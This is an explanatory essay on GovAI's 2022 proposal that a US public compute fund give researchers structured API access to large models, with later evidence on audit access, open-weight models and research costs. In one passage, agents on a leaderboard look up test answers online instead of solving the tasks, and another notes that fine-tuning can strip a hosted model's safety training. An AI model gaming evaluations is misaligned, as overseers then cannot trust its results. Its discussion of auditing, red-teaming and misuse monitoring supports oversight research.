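# GovAI's 2022 Proposal for Structured Model Access Through Public Compute Funds

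## Public compute funds, pretrained models and structured access

In *Compute Funds and Pre-trained Models*, published on 11 April 2022, Markus Anderljung, Lennart Heim and Toby Shevlane proposed that the planned US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) should give researchers controlled access to large AI models as well as computing power and data. The piece appeared on the research blog of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), an Oxford nonprofit. GovAI began in 2018 inside the university's Future of Humanity Institute and became independent in 2021, according to Heim and Anderljung (2022), in *Future of Compute Review*, a submission to a British government inquiry. Posts on the blog express their authors' views, so the proposal was not GovAI policy.

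The NAIRR was planned as a compute fund, the post's term for a public programme that gives researchers computing time or credits to buy it. Governments took up the idea because universities were dropping out of the most expensive kind of AI research.

### The compute divide

Compute is the computing power used to train or run an AI model. Anderljung and his co-authors reported that the compute behind state-of-the-art models had doubled every 5.7 months since 2012, which means it slightly more than quadrupled each year. The figure comes from *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, in which Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) estimated how many arithmetic operations went into the final training run of each of 123 milestone systems dating back to 1952. Before 2010, compute had doubled about every 20 months, roughly the pace at which computer chips improved.

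The 5.7-month doubling time covers milestone systems in general between 2012 and 2022, so "state-of-the-art" describes them only loosely. From late 2015 companies also began to train a separate class of models with 10 to 100 times the compute of their contemporaries. Compute within that class doubled every 9.9 months, or grew about 2.3-fold a year. The calculation included only 16 such models, and Sevilla and colleagues thought the slower rate might be noise. For the argument about universities, the initial jump in compute probably matters more than the growth rate after it, because a group that could not follow the companies in 2015 was far behind from the start.

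The cost of training large models also rose sharply. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) noted that about ten years earlier a graduate student had trained AlexNet, one of the larger models of its day, on a desktop machine for a few thousand dollars. GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, was a language model that cost several million. When they wrote, the largest language model that anyone could download for free had 20 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and companies' own models were roughly 10 to 100 times larger.

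The GovAI post added that every system to set a new record for training compute since 2016 had come from a private lab. (Heim's 2023 summary of *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* dates the run from 2015.) Sevilla and colleagues counted only seven record-setters between 2016 and 2022. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024), co-written by Heim, later used a broader measure: the quarter of 650 notable models that used the most compute for their time. University labs produced around 65% of these in the early 2010s and around 10% in the early 2020s. Of the 23 models with more than a billion parameters released in 2022, companies alone built 16 and universities alone built one.

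Money explains much of this, but Besiroglu and colleagues also give two other reasons: university groups rarely employ the specialist engineers that large training runs require, and academics are interested in a wider range of questions, many of which don't need a giant model. A public compute fund would do little about either.

These figures all date from around 2022, and the trend has not slowed since. Training compute for frontier language models is growing fivefold a year, according to the November 2026 update of Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. Companies produced over 90% of the notable models of 2025, according to the United Nations University.

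### What the NAIRR was meant to be

The American response began at Stanford. In late 2019 Fei-Fei Li and John Etchemendy, who directed the university's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), called for a national resource that would give researchers access to high-end computing and large government datasets, according to the preface to Stanford HAI's *Building a National AI Research Resource* (2021). Stanford and other leading computer science universities then lobbied for legislation. In January 2021 Congress passed a law that set up a Task Force to study whether the country should have such a resource and to draw up a plan for it.

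The National Science Foundation and the White House science office jointly led the Task Force, which started work in June 2021 with twelve members from universities, government and companies. Congress had defined the NAIRR as a system offering researchers and students compute, AI-ready datasets, educational tools and user support, and had listed nine topics the Task Force's plan must cover. These included ownership, governance, shared computing infrastructure, obstacles to using government data, security and privacy, but not access to trained AI models.

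In October 2021, Ho, King and colleagues at Stanford produced a detailed blueprint for the Task Force, *Building a National AI Research Resource*. They called compute and data "the two bottlenecks for high-quality AI research". On compute, they focused mostly on the "make or buy" decision, which was whether the government should build its own computing clusters or give researchers credits to spend with commercial cloud providers such as Amazon or Google. On hardware costs alone, owning is cheaper if the machines are busy nearly all the time. Renting is faster to set up, and AI researchers already know the commercial software. Ho and colleagues recommended starting with credits while running a pilot of publicly owned machines. They disclosed that HAI receives money and cloud computing support from several of the companies that would sell the credits, and stated that no donor was involved in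 the paper.

Ho and colleagues wanted most university faculty to get a basic compute allowance without competing for it, and anyone who needed more to have a streamlined application. They reasoned throughout that academics given computing power and data would build and study models themselves.

The NAIRR Task Force took a similar view in its interim report, issued in May 2022, a few weeks after the GovAI post. (The final report followed in January 2023.) The introduction to the interim report cites "large foundational models" that people can adapt to many tasks as a sign that AI research had entered a new era. But the chapter on what the NAIRR should contain has sections on data, compute, testbeds, a user interface and educational tools, and none on models.

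Ganguli and colleagues had already observed in February 2022 that academics could usually use the larger models only through an interface that a company controlled and might charge a lot for. But the remedy they proposed was a national research cloud, which meant more compute. Anderljung and his co-authors acknowledged that others had made similar claims, and added a plan for building model access into the public programme itself.

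### The terms, through one experiment

A study of bias in GPT-3, which the GovAI post uses as an example, shows what model access involves in practice. GPT-3 is a pretrained model. OpenAI trained it, at great expense, to predict the next word in hundreds of gigabytes of text, and other people could then study it or adapt it to many tasks. A model's weights are a very long list of numbers that store what it learned in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and alter it.

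Abid, Farooqi and Zou (2021), in *Persistent Anti-Muslim Bias in Large Language Models*, studied GPT-3 without having a copy of it. They used OpenAI's application programming interface (API), a way to send requests to a model that someone else hosts, and a web page that did the same job. They had GPT-3 continue the words "Two Muslims walked into a" 100 times. Running a trained model to get outputs like this is called inference. Sixty-six of the continuations contained words from a list of violent terms. When "Christians" replaced "Muslims", the share was about 13 to 15%. Adding a flattering sentence at the front, such as one calling Muslims hard-working, made violent continuations much rarer. With the six adjectives that worked best, the rate fell to 20%.

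So an API was enough to discover and measure a serious flaw, but it limited the methods researchers could use. The established way to look for bias was to examine a model's embeddings, the lists of numbers it uses to represent words, and OpenAI did not expose those at the time. Abid and colleagues had to ask GPT-3 to complete analogies instead. In 23% of runs, it matched "Muslim" with "terrorist".

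To train the bias away, Abid and colleagues would have needed fine-tuning, which means further training a pretrained model on a smaller dataset to change how it performs. Fine-tuning alters the model's weights, whereas adding a flattering sentence to the prompt does not. (They also call another of their experiments fine-tuning, but in it they seem only to have put worked examples into the prompt.) A host can offer fine-tuning through an API by doing the extra training on its own machines and keeping the result there. OpenAI had begun to do this for GPT-3 by the time of the GovAI post.

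### Structured access

The GovAI post took its idea of how researchers should access such models from *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022). Shevlane, then at the University of Oxford, first posted the paper in January 2022 and revised it on 11 April, the same day as the GovAI post. Structured access means letting people use or study a model under technical and contractual limits, usually without giving them the weights. The paper divides these limits into two kinds. Use controls determine who may use the model and for what. Some are built into the software, such as a filter that blocks certain outputs, and others are procedural, such as vetting applicants or forbidding spam. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from changing or copying the model to escape the use controls. Without them, the use controls do little, because a person with the weights can retrain the model until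 its safeguards are gone.

Structured access is based on the idea that a file of model weights is both information, which people can copy and pass on, and a tool, which does useful work on the right computer. It lets people use the model while the host keeps the weights.

Shevlane doubts that a developer can get the same result by publishing a model in part. Microsoft researchers tried this with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose replies were often offensive, by releasing the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. Users could do nothing with the chatbot until they found a substitute for that code online, and then they could use it however they liked. A developer also cannot take back information that turns out to be dangerous, or be sure that the first recipients will keep it to themselves.

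Unlike structured access, open release lets anyone download a model's weights. It gives researchers the most freedom, and Shevlane fully acknowledges its benefits to science in the blog version, *Sharing Powerful AI Models*. But once the weights are public, the developer cannot monitor or stop what people do with the model. Full secrecy avoids that problem but prevents outside scrutiny. Shevlane noted that developers had not shared many of the previous year's most capable models, so nobody outside could check whether they were safe.

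An ordinary commercial API is harder to tell apart from structured access, since Shevlane's main example of structured access, GPT-3, was a commercial API. It qualified because OpenAI controlled how it was used. The company approved applications built on the model, banned uses such as targeted political advertising, monitored traffic and could cut off users who broke its rules. Without these controls, the API would have protected the weights equally well but would not have restricted how people used the model.

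Shevlane also wanted researchers to be able to do more with a model than paying customers can. They might have special logins with deeper access, or experiment on copies of the model from earlier stages of its training, which would stay on the developer's machines. They might also submit code that analyses the model's inner workings and receive only the results. This last arrangement would address the problem Abid and colleagues ran into, although Shevlane leaves open how much of a model's internals a developer can expose before an attacker could rebuild the model.

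Meta's OPT-175B is a borderline case of structured access. In 2022 Meta gave the weights of this language model, which is the same size as GPT-3, to approved researchers under a licence. The approval process and contractual limits meant that this was clearly not open release, but each approved researcher held a copy of the model. Shevlane's paper says little about licences except that developers could combine them with technical methods. It counts giving software to a select group as a use control, but a less secure one than cloud hosting because the developer cannot watch what happens next. It also says that GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model whose smaller versions were released first, does not qualify as structured access, partly because nothing prevented users from modifying them. By that standard, OPT-175B is closer to selective disclosure. Its release was still better for scientists in one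 respect, because having the weights let them examine everything inside the model if they had the hardware and engineering skill to run it, though many academics had neither.

The most natural objection to structured access is that it leaves power with the companies. Shevlane answers first that open release lets each user do as they like with a model but gives them no say in how anyone else uses it. That say requires rules, and rules require some control over access. Second, the developer need not make the decisions, because governments or an independent body could set the terms. The first answer seems right as far as it goes, but the second relies on institutions that did not exist in 2022, when OpenAI decided who could use GPT-3 and for what.

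Hosting a model under controls is also expensive, and Shevlane worried that university labs could not afford to do it for their own models. The paper therefore suggests a "GitHub for structured access", named after the site where programmers share code. This central repository would host models from many developers and employ experts to decide who may use which capabilities. The GovAI post proposed that the NAIRR do much of this job. It asked the NAIRR to provide the infrastructure, let researchers spend their compute budgets on hosted models, and look for ways to bring in models from companies, universities and government agencies.

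## What the authors asked a compute fund to provide

Anderljung and colleagues asked the NAIRR to build a platform that would let researchers work on large pretrained models through an API, with protections against misuse. Their other two recommendations covered how researchers would pay to use the platform and how the NAIRR could persuade developers to make models available on it.

The authors recommended that compute budgets cover the fees for using hosted models, even when the host is a company. A compute grant normally buys time on machines, but someone studying a hosted model pays the host for each request. The platform would be of little use if grants covered only machine time.

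### From application to results

The authors only sketched the platform, so an invented project may help show how its parts fit together. Suppose a university group wants to repeat the study of anti-Muslim bias in GPT-3 on two newer models. Another university trained the first with NAIRR compute, and the NAIRR hosts it. A company owns the second and prefers to keep it on its own servers.

The group gets a compute budget from the NAIRR and finds both models on the platform. Researchers would have easy access to most models but would have to apply for any with a high potential for misuse. Here, the company's model needs an application and the university's does not. Once approved, the group sends the same prompts to both models through the same interface and compares the answers. Its compute budget covers the use of both models. It then fine-tunes each model on a small set of texts to see whether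 the bias shrinks, and looks for the source of the bias in the models' inner workings. The authors wanted the platform to support both fine-tuning and this kind of internal study. The group ends up with its outputs and measurements, while the weights stay with their hosts.

The application step is based on Ho and colleagues' suggestion of tiered access for sensitive datasets. Anderljung and his co-authors added that the NAIRR could limit how researchers query or modify certain models, and that it should monitor API use for suspicious activity, such as someone generating large amounts of political content. They worried that criminals, propagandists or autocratic governments might exploit models trained with public money.

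These safeguards would sometimes catch legitimate research. A bias study may need a model to produce violent sentences about a religious group repeatedly, which looks much like abuse in a usage log. The authors did not discuss who would review applications or how a researcher could appeal after losing access.

### Getting developers to take part

Anderljung and his co-authors expected the biggest challenge to be obtaining the models, especially those of private companies. They hoped that some developers would take part to advance science, to learn about flaws that outsiders found, or to improve their reputation. Customers might trust a company's safety claims more if independent researchers had checked them. The NAIRR could also pay companies, and could reassure them about their intellectual property by maintaining high cybersecurity standards.

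The authors cited Facebook and Twitter as a precedent because both had recently opened APIs for researchers. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) describes social media platforms suspending researchers' accounts and sending them cease-and-desist letters, which makes the example look less encouraging. A company that opens an API voluntarily can also restrict it later.

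The NAIRR would have more leverage over anyone who needed its resources. It could tell universities that it expected models trained with its compute to appear on the platform. It could offer government agencies compute or data in exchange for access to their more influential models, similar to an idea Ho and colleagues had proposed for datasets. The authors thought access could even be mandatory for high-stakes government models that needed outside scrutiny. These approaches would not work on large AI companies, which already have plenty of compute.

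The authors therefore suggested starting with academics, who have less reason than companies to keep their models private. Researchers who trained large models on the NAIRR would want to share them, but open release might sometimes be risky. If the NAIRR hosted the models, researchers could share them under controls, and the platform would have a working example to show companies and agencies. This order seems sensible, but it puts off the models that matter most to the argument, since the authors wrote because universities could no longer afford to train the largest ones.

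### More review for more compute

On 30 June 2022, two of the three authors, Heim and Anderljung, sent the proposal to the Task Force. Their *Comments on the interim report of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2022) repeated the three recommendations and added a fourth, that projects that receive more compute should face more review. They approved of the interim report's protections for sensitive data but thought it gave too little attention to the risks of models that people would build with the NAIRR's resources.

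Compute is scarce, so the NAIRR would have to choose between applicants. Heim and Anderljung wanted it to consider how responsibly applicants work as well as scientific merit. Projects with small allocations would face few conditions or none. Their researchers might describe their plans and sign a code of conduct, and the NAIRR would make spot checks. If a project received a large allocation, it might have to follow the risk management framework that the federal standards agency NIST was then drafting, go through a longer review and agree to rules on publication and use. The NAIRR could also require outside audits or red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Or the developers could first open the model to a few dozen researchers and pay a bounty to anyone who found a flaw.

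The proposal uses compute to gauge potential harm because models trained with more compute tend to perform better, and better models have more uses, both good and bad. Data quality matters too, but researchers have no agreed way to measure it. Intended use alone is a poor guide because people can repurpose models, for example by using a drug discovery tool to design toxic substances. Even the developers of a general-purpose model may not know what it can do. Heim and Anderljung still wanted the NAIRR to consider stricter rules for fields such as health care and biometric identification.

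The drug discovery example also shows a weakness in using compute as a proxy. Leading protein-folding models need much less compute than leading language models, as Heim and Anderljung point out, so a threshold set for language could miss a dangerous model in biology. They suggest separate thresholds for different fields, each perhaps a fraction of the compute used in a leading model's final training run. Someone would still have to work out which fields need low thresholds.

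Fine-tuning is another gap because it takes very little compute. A project with a small allocation could make a powerful hosted model more dangerous without reaching a higher tier. The rules in the April post would cover this case because they depend on which model a researcher uses. The NAIRR would need both sets of rules.

The fund would also need to know what people were running. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024), whose many co-authors include Heim and Anderljung, lists as an open problem how to check that researchers use public compute for its stated purpose without invading their privacy.

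### How much an API can replace

Anderljung and colleagues accepted that downloaded weights usually give researchers more flexibility than an API does. But they thought hosts could narrow the gap until research through an API was "only minimally restrictive". They pointed to the fine-tuning that several companies already sold through their APIs, and to the possibility of studying a model's inner workings remotely.

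Commercial APIs did not develop that way. Reuel and colleagues cite Benjamin Bucknall and Robert Trager's 2023 report, *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, among other work, for the conclusion that current APIs lack the depth and flexibility that much research needs. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (Anderljung, Smith and colleagues, 2023), to which Bucknall also contributed, refers to the same report in its list of what outside researchers need. They need to control how the model selects words, see the probabilities behind each selection, fine-tune the model, and use older and smaller versions as well as the "base model" as it was before safety training. A host could supply the base model through an API. Researchers may also need access to the model's internal states.

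*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case for deeper access. With black-box access, a tester can only send inputs and read outputs. There are far too many possible inputs to try, so this testing can prove that a flaw exists but can't rule one out. Take sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to pander to its user's views. A tester can pose as a conservative and then as a liberal and compare the answers, but even matching answers cover only the questions asked. A tester who can see the model's internal states can check whether they reveal the user's political leaning. If they don't, that is stronger evidence that the model will not pander in this way.

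The table simplifies a longer one by Casper and colleagues. Gradients, in the third row, show how small changes to an input would affect the output, which makes it much easier to find inputs that cause failures.

| Task | Inputs and outputs only | Output probabilities as well | Indirect access to internals | Full access to weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test the model with chosen prompts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
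| Use probabilities to search for failures | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Use gradients to search for failures | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Study or alter internal states | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Fine-tune freely | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Copy the model | No | No | No | Yes |

The fourth column is what Casper and colleagues call "de facto white-box" access, in which researchers run whatever analysis they like on the host's machines but cannot copy the weights. So their paper, despite its title, supports the idea that a good enough API could allow nearly everything that having the weights does. They object to the APIs that companies actually offer. They also warn that nobody has yet worked out how to make an API comprehensive, flexible and secure at once, because some measurements would let a researcher reconstruct parts of the model. One proposed workaround gives researchers a mock model on which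 to develop their tests, which the host then runs on the real one. Some evidence, such as training data and the developer's own test results, is outside the model.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. It notes that black-box access carries fewer risks than deeper access, works for any kind of model and shows how the system would behave in practice. The paper does not settle when auditors need deeper access.

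Deeper access also makes misuse harder to prevent. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) points out that fine-tuning can remove a hosted model's safety training, sometimes when the user means no harm. The 2022 post called for the same platform to offer fine-tuning and protect against misuse. It would presumably resolve this conflict by limiting how users can change the riskiest models, but those are the models outsiders most need to examine closely.

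### The National Deep Inference Fabric

Researchers could already study a model's internals remotely in 2022. Anthropic had built Garçon, which let its own researchers inspect and modify large models on a remote cluster, according to *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024). But Garçon ran any code it received, so users could not safely share a copy of a model and each needed their own.

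The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) offers something similar to researchers in general. The National Science Foundation, which leads the NAIRR, funds it. A researcher writes an experiment on their own computer with a software library called NNsight. The library turns the code into a list of operations specifying which of the model's internal values to read or change, and when. NDIF carries out these operations while the model runs and sends back only the results the researcher asked to save. Many researchers can share one running model because nobody's changes to it are permanent.

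In one example, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues gave a language model the words "The truth is the" and set three of its artificial neurons to a high value, which reversed the meaning of its answer. The experiment takes three lines of code, and researchers can run it on NDIF instead of locally by adding a short instruction. NNsight also supports gradients, changes to weights and training loops, so it covers most of what they do with a downloaded model.

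Cost is a large part of its appeal. Solaiman and colleagues estimated that the chips needed to run DeepSeek v3, a large model whose weights anyone can download (an "open-weight" model), cost at least $256,000. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues surveyed 184 papers on the inner workings of models and found that 60.6% of those published since February 2023 studied only models that scored below 40% on a standard knowledge test, although much stronger open-weight models were available by then. In speed tests on models of up to 66 billion parameters, larger models took longer to load on a researcher's own allocation of machines, while NDIF already had its models loaded. Sending an experiment to NDIF over the network added a roughly constant delay, so NDIF was faster for models of 3 billion parameters or more.

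This supports the 2022 claim about flexibility, at least in engineering terms. NDIF works only with open-weight models, so it doesn't test whether a host can offer the same flexibility while keeping the weights secret. Its developers say companies could adopt the system for closed models. Those companies would have to control which internal values researchers could save, so they would still face the unsolved security problem.

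Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that no outside evaluator has piloted white-box access to a closed model. They think companies could already offer more fine-tuning and output probabilities at little risk. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators, without defining it, and gives 20 business days as enough time for most evaluations. Evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week.

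Commercial access has become more limited in one respect. In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) write that they know of no closed model since GPT-3 and its contemporary Jurassic-1 that lets researchers look up the probability of any word they choose.

### Models that change or disappear

A downloaded model stays the same until its owner changes it, but a host can change or withdraw a model at any time. Michaelov and colleagues cite a test of recognising prime numbers in which the results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 shifted by as much as 60% between OpenAI's March and June 2023 versions. Both of those GPT-3.5 versions are no longer available. The original GPT-3 models are also unavailable, so nobody can rerun the 2021 bias study on the system it describes.

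Researchers also can't be sure what they are testing. A commercial chatbot may combine a language model with hidden instructions, filters and web search. If a newer chatbot gave no violent answers about Muslims, the model might be less biased, or a filter might have removed them. Michaelov and colleagues conclude that closed models in their current form are unsuitable for most research that evaluates, compares or explains language models. They make exceptions for showing that a system can do something at all, and for studying the effects of products that people use.

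They suggest that hosts let users choose an exact version, keep old versions available for a reasonable period and give assurances that they have done so. They know of no company that does all this. The NAIRR could do it for models on its own servers, but a company would still control any model it hosted itself. The 2022 post allowed for both arrangements but did not ask hosts to keep old versions. With hindsight this looks like an oversight, since the NAIRR could have made stable versions a condition of payment.

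### Who gets access

Companies that decide who may study their models can favour friendly researchers. Longpre and colleagues report that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts during public interest research. Midjourney repeatedly banned an artist who was investigating whether its image generator copied existing works. Companies often did not tell applicants to their researcher access programmes that they had been rejected, and knowing someone at the company seemed to help. Much of this evidence comes from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues. They admit that the sample is skewed because it leaves out people who never tried such research for fear of the consequences, so the problem could be larger than it appears.

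Longpre and colleagues asked companies to promise not to sue or ban researchers who act in good faith. They also proposed that companies let independent bodies decide who gets access, and named the NAIRR as a suitable place to try this. Each body would vouch for its researchers and take responsibility for any misuse, which the company could trace through the body's API keys. Meta had already made a similar arrangement for its social media data, with the University of Michigan as intermediary. Anderljung and colleagues had reached much the same view in 2023. They warned that whoever controls access can effectively veto outside scrutiny, and suggested that the NAIRR could manage an API for researchers.

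As an independent gatekeeper, the NAIRR could also protect researchers from the companies they study, a role the 2022 post barely discussed. The post presented the platform mainly as infrastructure and a guard against misuse. Companies would still have to agree to the arrangement, and Longpre and colleagues warn that a company could accept only a few partners or leave out its sharpest critics.

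## The prediction behind the proposal and how it has held up

Anderljung and colleagues wanted a compute fund to offer model access because they expected academic AI research to rely more on large pretrained models and researchers to access those models mainly through APIs. The post treats these changes as a single trend, but the first could happen without the second. If academics came to depend on pretrained models that anyone can download, a fund could give them machines to run the models on and would have less need for a platform with access controls.

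GovAI's April 2022 proposal said AI research was still far from this state and cited only early signs of it. Several papers at EMNLP 2021, a leading conference on language processing, had evaluated existing models, and dozens of studies had used the GPT-3 API.

### The five premises

Three of the five premises in GovAI's proposal explain why academics would turn to pretrained models. First, training a leading model costs too much for a university. The proposal cites estimates of $4.6 million for GPT-3, about twice that for DeepMind's 2021 language model Gopher, and $9 million to $17 million for Google's PaLM. Second, studying a model that someone else has trained costs very little. Third, academics are well suited to scrutinizing models, since many of them give up a much higher salary because they want to understand how things work. The proposal also says academics are more likely to worry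 about companies' profit motives.

The other two premises concern APIs. Developers have reasons to withhold their weights, since a company that hosts its own model can charge for each use and cut off people who misuse it. Hosted models are also easier to use, because running a large model takes hardware and engineering skill that students often lack. The authors expected researchers to leave this work to specialists, as they already rely on other people's software libraries.

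### What a study costs

The proposal's main example of cheap research was a study of anti-Muslim bias in GPT-3 by Abid and colleagues. GovAI guessed that the researchers had sent fewer than 10,000 prompts of about 20 tokens each (a token is a word or part of a word) and received 10,000 answers of the same length, for a total of 400,000 tokens. At OpenAI's price of $0.06 per 1,000 tokens, the study would have cost about $24. GovAI allowed $100 to be safe.

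The proposal then extends this calculation to all AI doctoral students at US universities. About 4,700 finish each year, so if a doctorate takes four years, there are around 19,000 students at any time. Paying for five such studies per student would cost 19,000 × 5 × $100, or $9.5 million. The proposal estimates that a single training run of Gopher cost about $9.2 million.

The comparison shows how expensive training is, but it covers only the API fees for one simple prompting study. At the time, OpenAI charged $120 to fine-tune GPT-3 on a million tokens, so one such run would use about a quarter of the $500 each student would get. The comparison also leaves out the engineers and servers that the NAIRR would need for its platform.

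Simple prompting has become even cheaper since then. At the September 2025 prices listed in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), the same 400,000 tokens would cost about $18 with Claude Opus 4.1 and about 10 cents with Gemini 2.0 Flash.

But much current research tests AI agents, which call a model repeatedly and use tools such as a web browser to complete a task. The leaderboard team ran nine models on nine sets of test tasks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service. The 21,730 attempts used more than 2.5 billion tokens and cost about $40,000, which is 400 times the allowance for the bias study. Among other things, the team found that agents looked up the answers to a test online instead of solving it, and booked flights with the wrong credit card.

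A student would not normally test nine models at once, but *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of testing just one agent on eight of these task sets at roughly $800, which is still more than the student's $500. One attempt per task is also a poor measure of reliability. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) describes an agent whose success rate fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when it had to succeed eight times in a row. Running the whole leaderboard eight times would cost about $320,000. All these figures are rough. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) found that the costs on agent leaderboards can differ from standardised estimates by a factor of up to 11.7.

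Even $320,000 is less than 4% of the estimate for training Gopher, so the premise that studying a model is much cheaper than training one still holds. But $100 per study is now badly out of date as a guide to how much money researchers need. The rising cost of agent research strengthens the proposal's case for letting compute budgets cover API fees.

### Which models researchers use

Besiroglu and colleagues found that academics were turning to pretrained models, but to ones they could download. They searched papers from NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, for mentions of BERT, a language model whose weights Google released in 2018, and two variants. They then checked which papers had used or studied these models. The number of such papers rose from 20 in 2019 to 65 in 2021, when these made up 2.8% of the conference's papers.

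They linked this shift to the compute divide. Across 25 subfields of machine learning and about 1.2 million publications, a 10% rise in compute-related words in abstracts was associated with a 1.73% fall in the share of papers by academic-only teams, and a 2.76% fall in language modelling. These are correlations, and words in abstracts are a crude measure of compute, but the researchers also found that industry teams at NeurIPS reported using hardware five times as powerful as that of other teams.

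Besiroglu and colleagues expected academics to do more research on open models, and companies to keep releasing them. A company that publishes a model gets free testing from outsiders, recruits who already know its tools, and customers for related products. This supports the 2022 prediction about pretrained models and is evidence against the one about APIs. The BERT count is weak evidence about APIs, though, because it covers one family of small models at one conference and there is no matching count for hosted models.

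Heim co-wrote both the 2022 post and the later paper. The two forecasts are easier to reconcile if the first is about the most capable models and the second is about models academics can afford to run. Besiroglu and colleagues noted that leading companies might withhold their best work. In a sample of 94 NeurIPS papers that introduced new models, industry-only teams were about 32 percentage points less likely than academic-only teams to publish their code.

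Two much larger studies have since looked at what scientists use. In *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier*, Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) examined 522,248 papers that cited at least one of 1,629 pretrained models, and judged from the text around each citation whether the researchers had used the model. The share of all scientific publications that used one of these models rose from 0.06% in 2016 to 1.5% in 2024. It reached 19% in computer science and 38% in linguistics. This is good evidence for the prediction about pretrained models, and it covers fields well beyond AI research.

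The same study's evidence on APIs is mixed. Since 2019, 78% of the models that scientists adopted had open weights, but many of these were small image-recognition models, which the 2022 prediction did not cover. From 2020 to 2023, the use of closed models grew by 423% a year, compared with 24% for open ones, and much of that growth came from very large language models. Scientists fine-tuned or otherwise customised open models in 40% of cases, compared with 18% for closed models.

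Dunivin (2026), *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, provides a closer test because it covers only large language models and runs to June 2026. Dunivin searched 21 million articles for model names and trained classifiers to tell whether a paper used a model or only mentioned it. This produced 157,446 papers. Those that used a single family of models are the most informative, because the researchers had to choose one. In 2023, OpenAI's GPT family appeared in 80.9% of these papers, which is broadly consistent with the GovAI post's prediction. By 2026 its share had dropped to 44.2%, and families with mostly open weights accounted for 44.0%. Closed models kept a small majority, but the trend ran against the prediction.

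Most of the change came from China. Chinese models made up 60.5% of the open-weight choices in 2026, led by Alibaba's Qwen, while the share of papers using Meta's Llama had fallen since 2025. After adjusting for other factors, Dunivin estimated that about 52% of single-family papers by researchers at Chinese institutions used an open-weight model, compared with about 28% of those with no visible link to China. The prediction about APIs was therefore considerably more accurate for the researchers an American compute fund might serve than for researchers worldwide.

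Counting open-weight models also understates how much researchers rely on APIs. Many people send requests to a copy of Qwen or Llama hosted by a cloud company to avoid running the model themselves. But they could switch to another host or download the weights, whereas the 2022 prediction was about models that researchers could reach only through an API.

### What researchers asked for in 2024

In May 2024 the National Science Foundation paid for a workshop on what the NAIRR should provide. Gil and Jha (2024) describe ten common kinds of AI research that needed large-scale resources in *Final Report of the 2024 NSF Workshop on Envisioning National Resources*. Four were in machine learning generally, such as testing new algorithms or working with very large datasets. The other six involved generative AI, and only one of those was training a large model from scratch. The other five started with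 an existing model and involved analysing it, fine-tuning or compressing it, probing it with prompts, combining it with structured knowledge, or building agents around it. Researchers had come to depend on pretrained models, as the post predicted.

Participants were much less happy to depend on APIs. They complained about the fees and about how little research a hidden model allows. Gil and Jha write that work needing only API access, such as inventing new prompting methods, had come to dominate the academic literature because academics lacked the compute to properly investigate deeper questions, such as how a model stores knowledge or which parts of its training data give it the ability to reason. Participants asked for fully open community models, including the training data, which companies rarely publish even when they release weights.

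The workshop also showed that research on existing models needs more hardware than the bias study suggests. According to Gil and Jha's summary of requirements, many researchers will need 100 chips or more, and "everyone" will need four to eight. Solaiman and colleagues put the price of an Nvidia H100 chip at about $25,000, so four to eight would cost $100,000 to $200,000, although several people can share them.

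The participants' experience supports the 2022 proposal on ease of use. Graduate students often ran their group's machines, and replacing failed parts and updating software took time away from their research. The report suggested setting up APIs for open community models, which would give researchers a hosted service while still giving them access to the model itself. This resembles the platform in the GovAI post, except that the weights would not be secret.

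The workshop provides less support for the premise that academics are well placed to scrutinise companies. Many AI professors held part-time jobs in industry to get the computing power, data and models that their universities lacked, and they often could not publish what they did there. Besiroglu and colleagues argue that academic scrutiny is valuable because it is independent. They mention that Google reportedly dismissed an employee after the employee co-wrote a critical 2021 paper on large language models. A professor who needs a company's computing power has some of the same reasons to be careful about criticising it.

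### How far open models trail closed ones

GovAI correctly predicted that companies would withhold their most capable models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that the highest-scoring model available to the public as of 3 December 2026 was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which is closed. It measures the gap by counting the days since a closed model first reached the score of the best open-weight model. China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177. Companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released.

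Other measures show a somewhat wider gap. Epoch AI calculated an average of four months for the first part of 2026. In cybersecurity, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months as of October. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months in its earlier internal tests. *How far behind are open models* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance.

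A model that is a few months old is good enough for much academic work. Researchers can learn a lot about how language models represent facts by studying Kimi, for example. But testing whether a product that millions of people are using this month is biased requires studying that product, and researchers need an API to study the leading ones. The post's argument for API access now applies mostly to research on current products.

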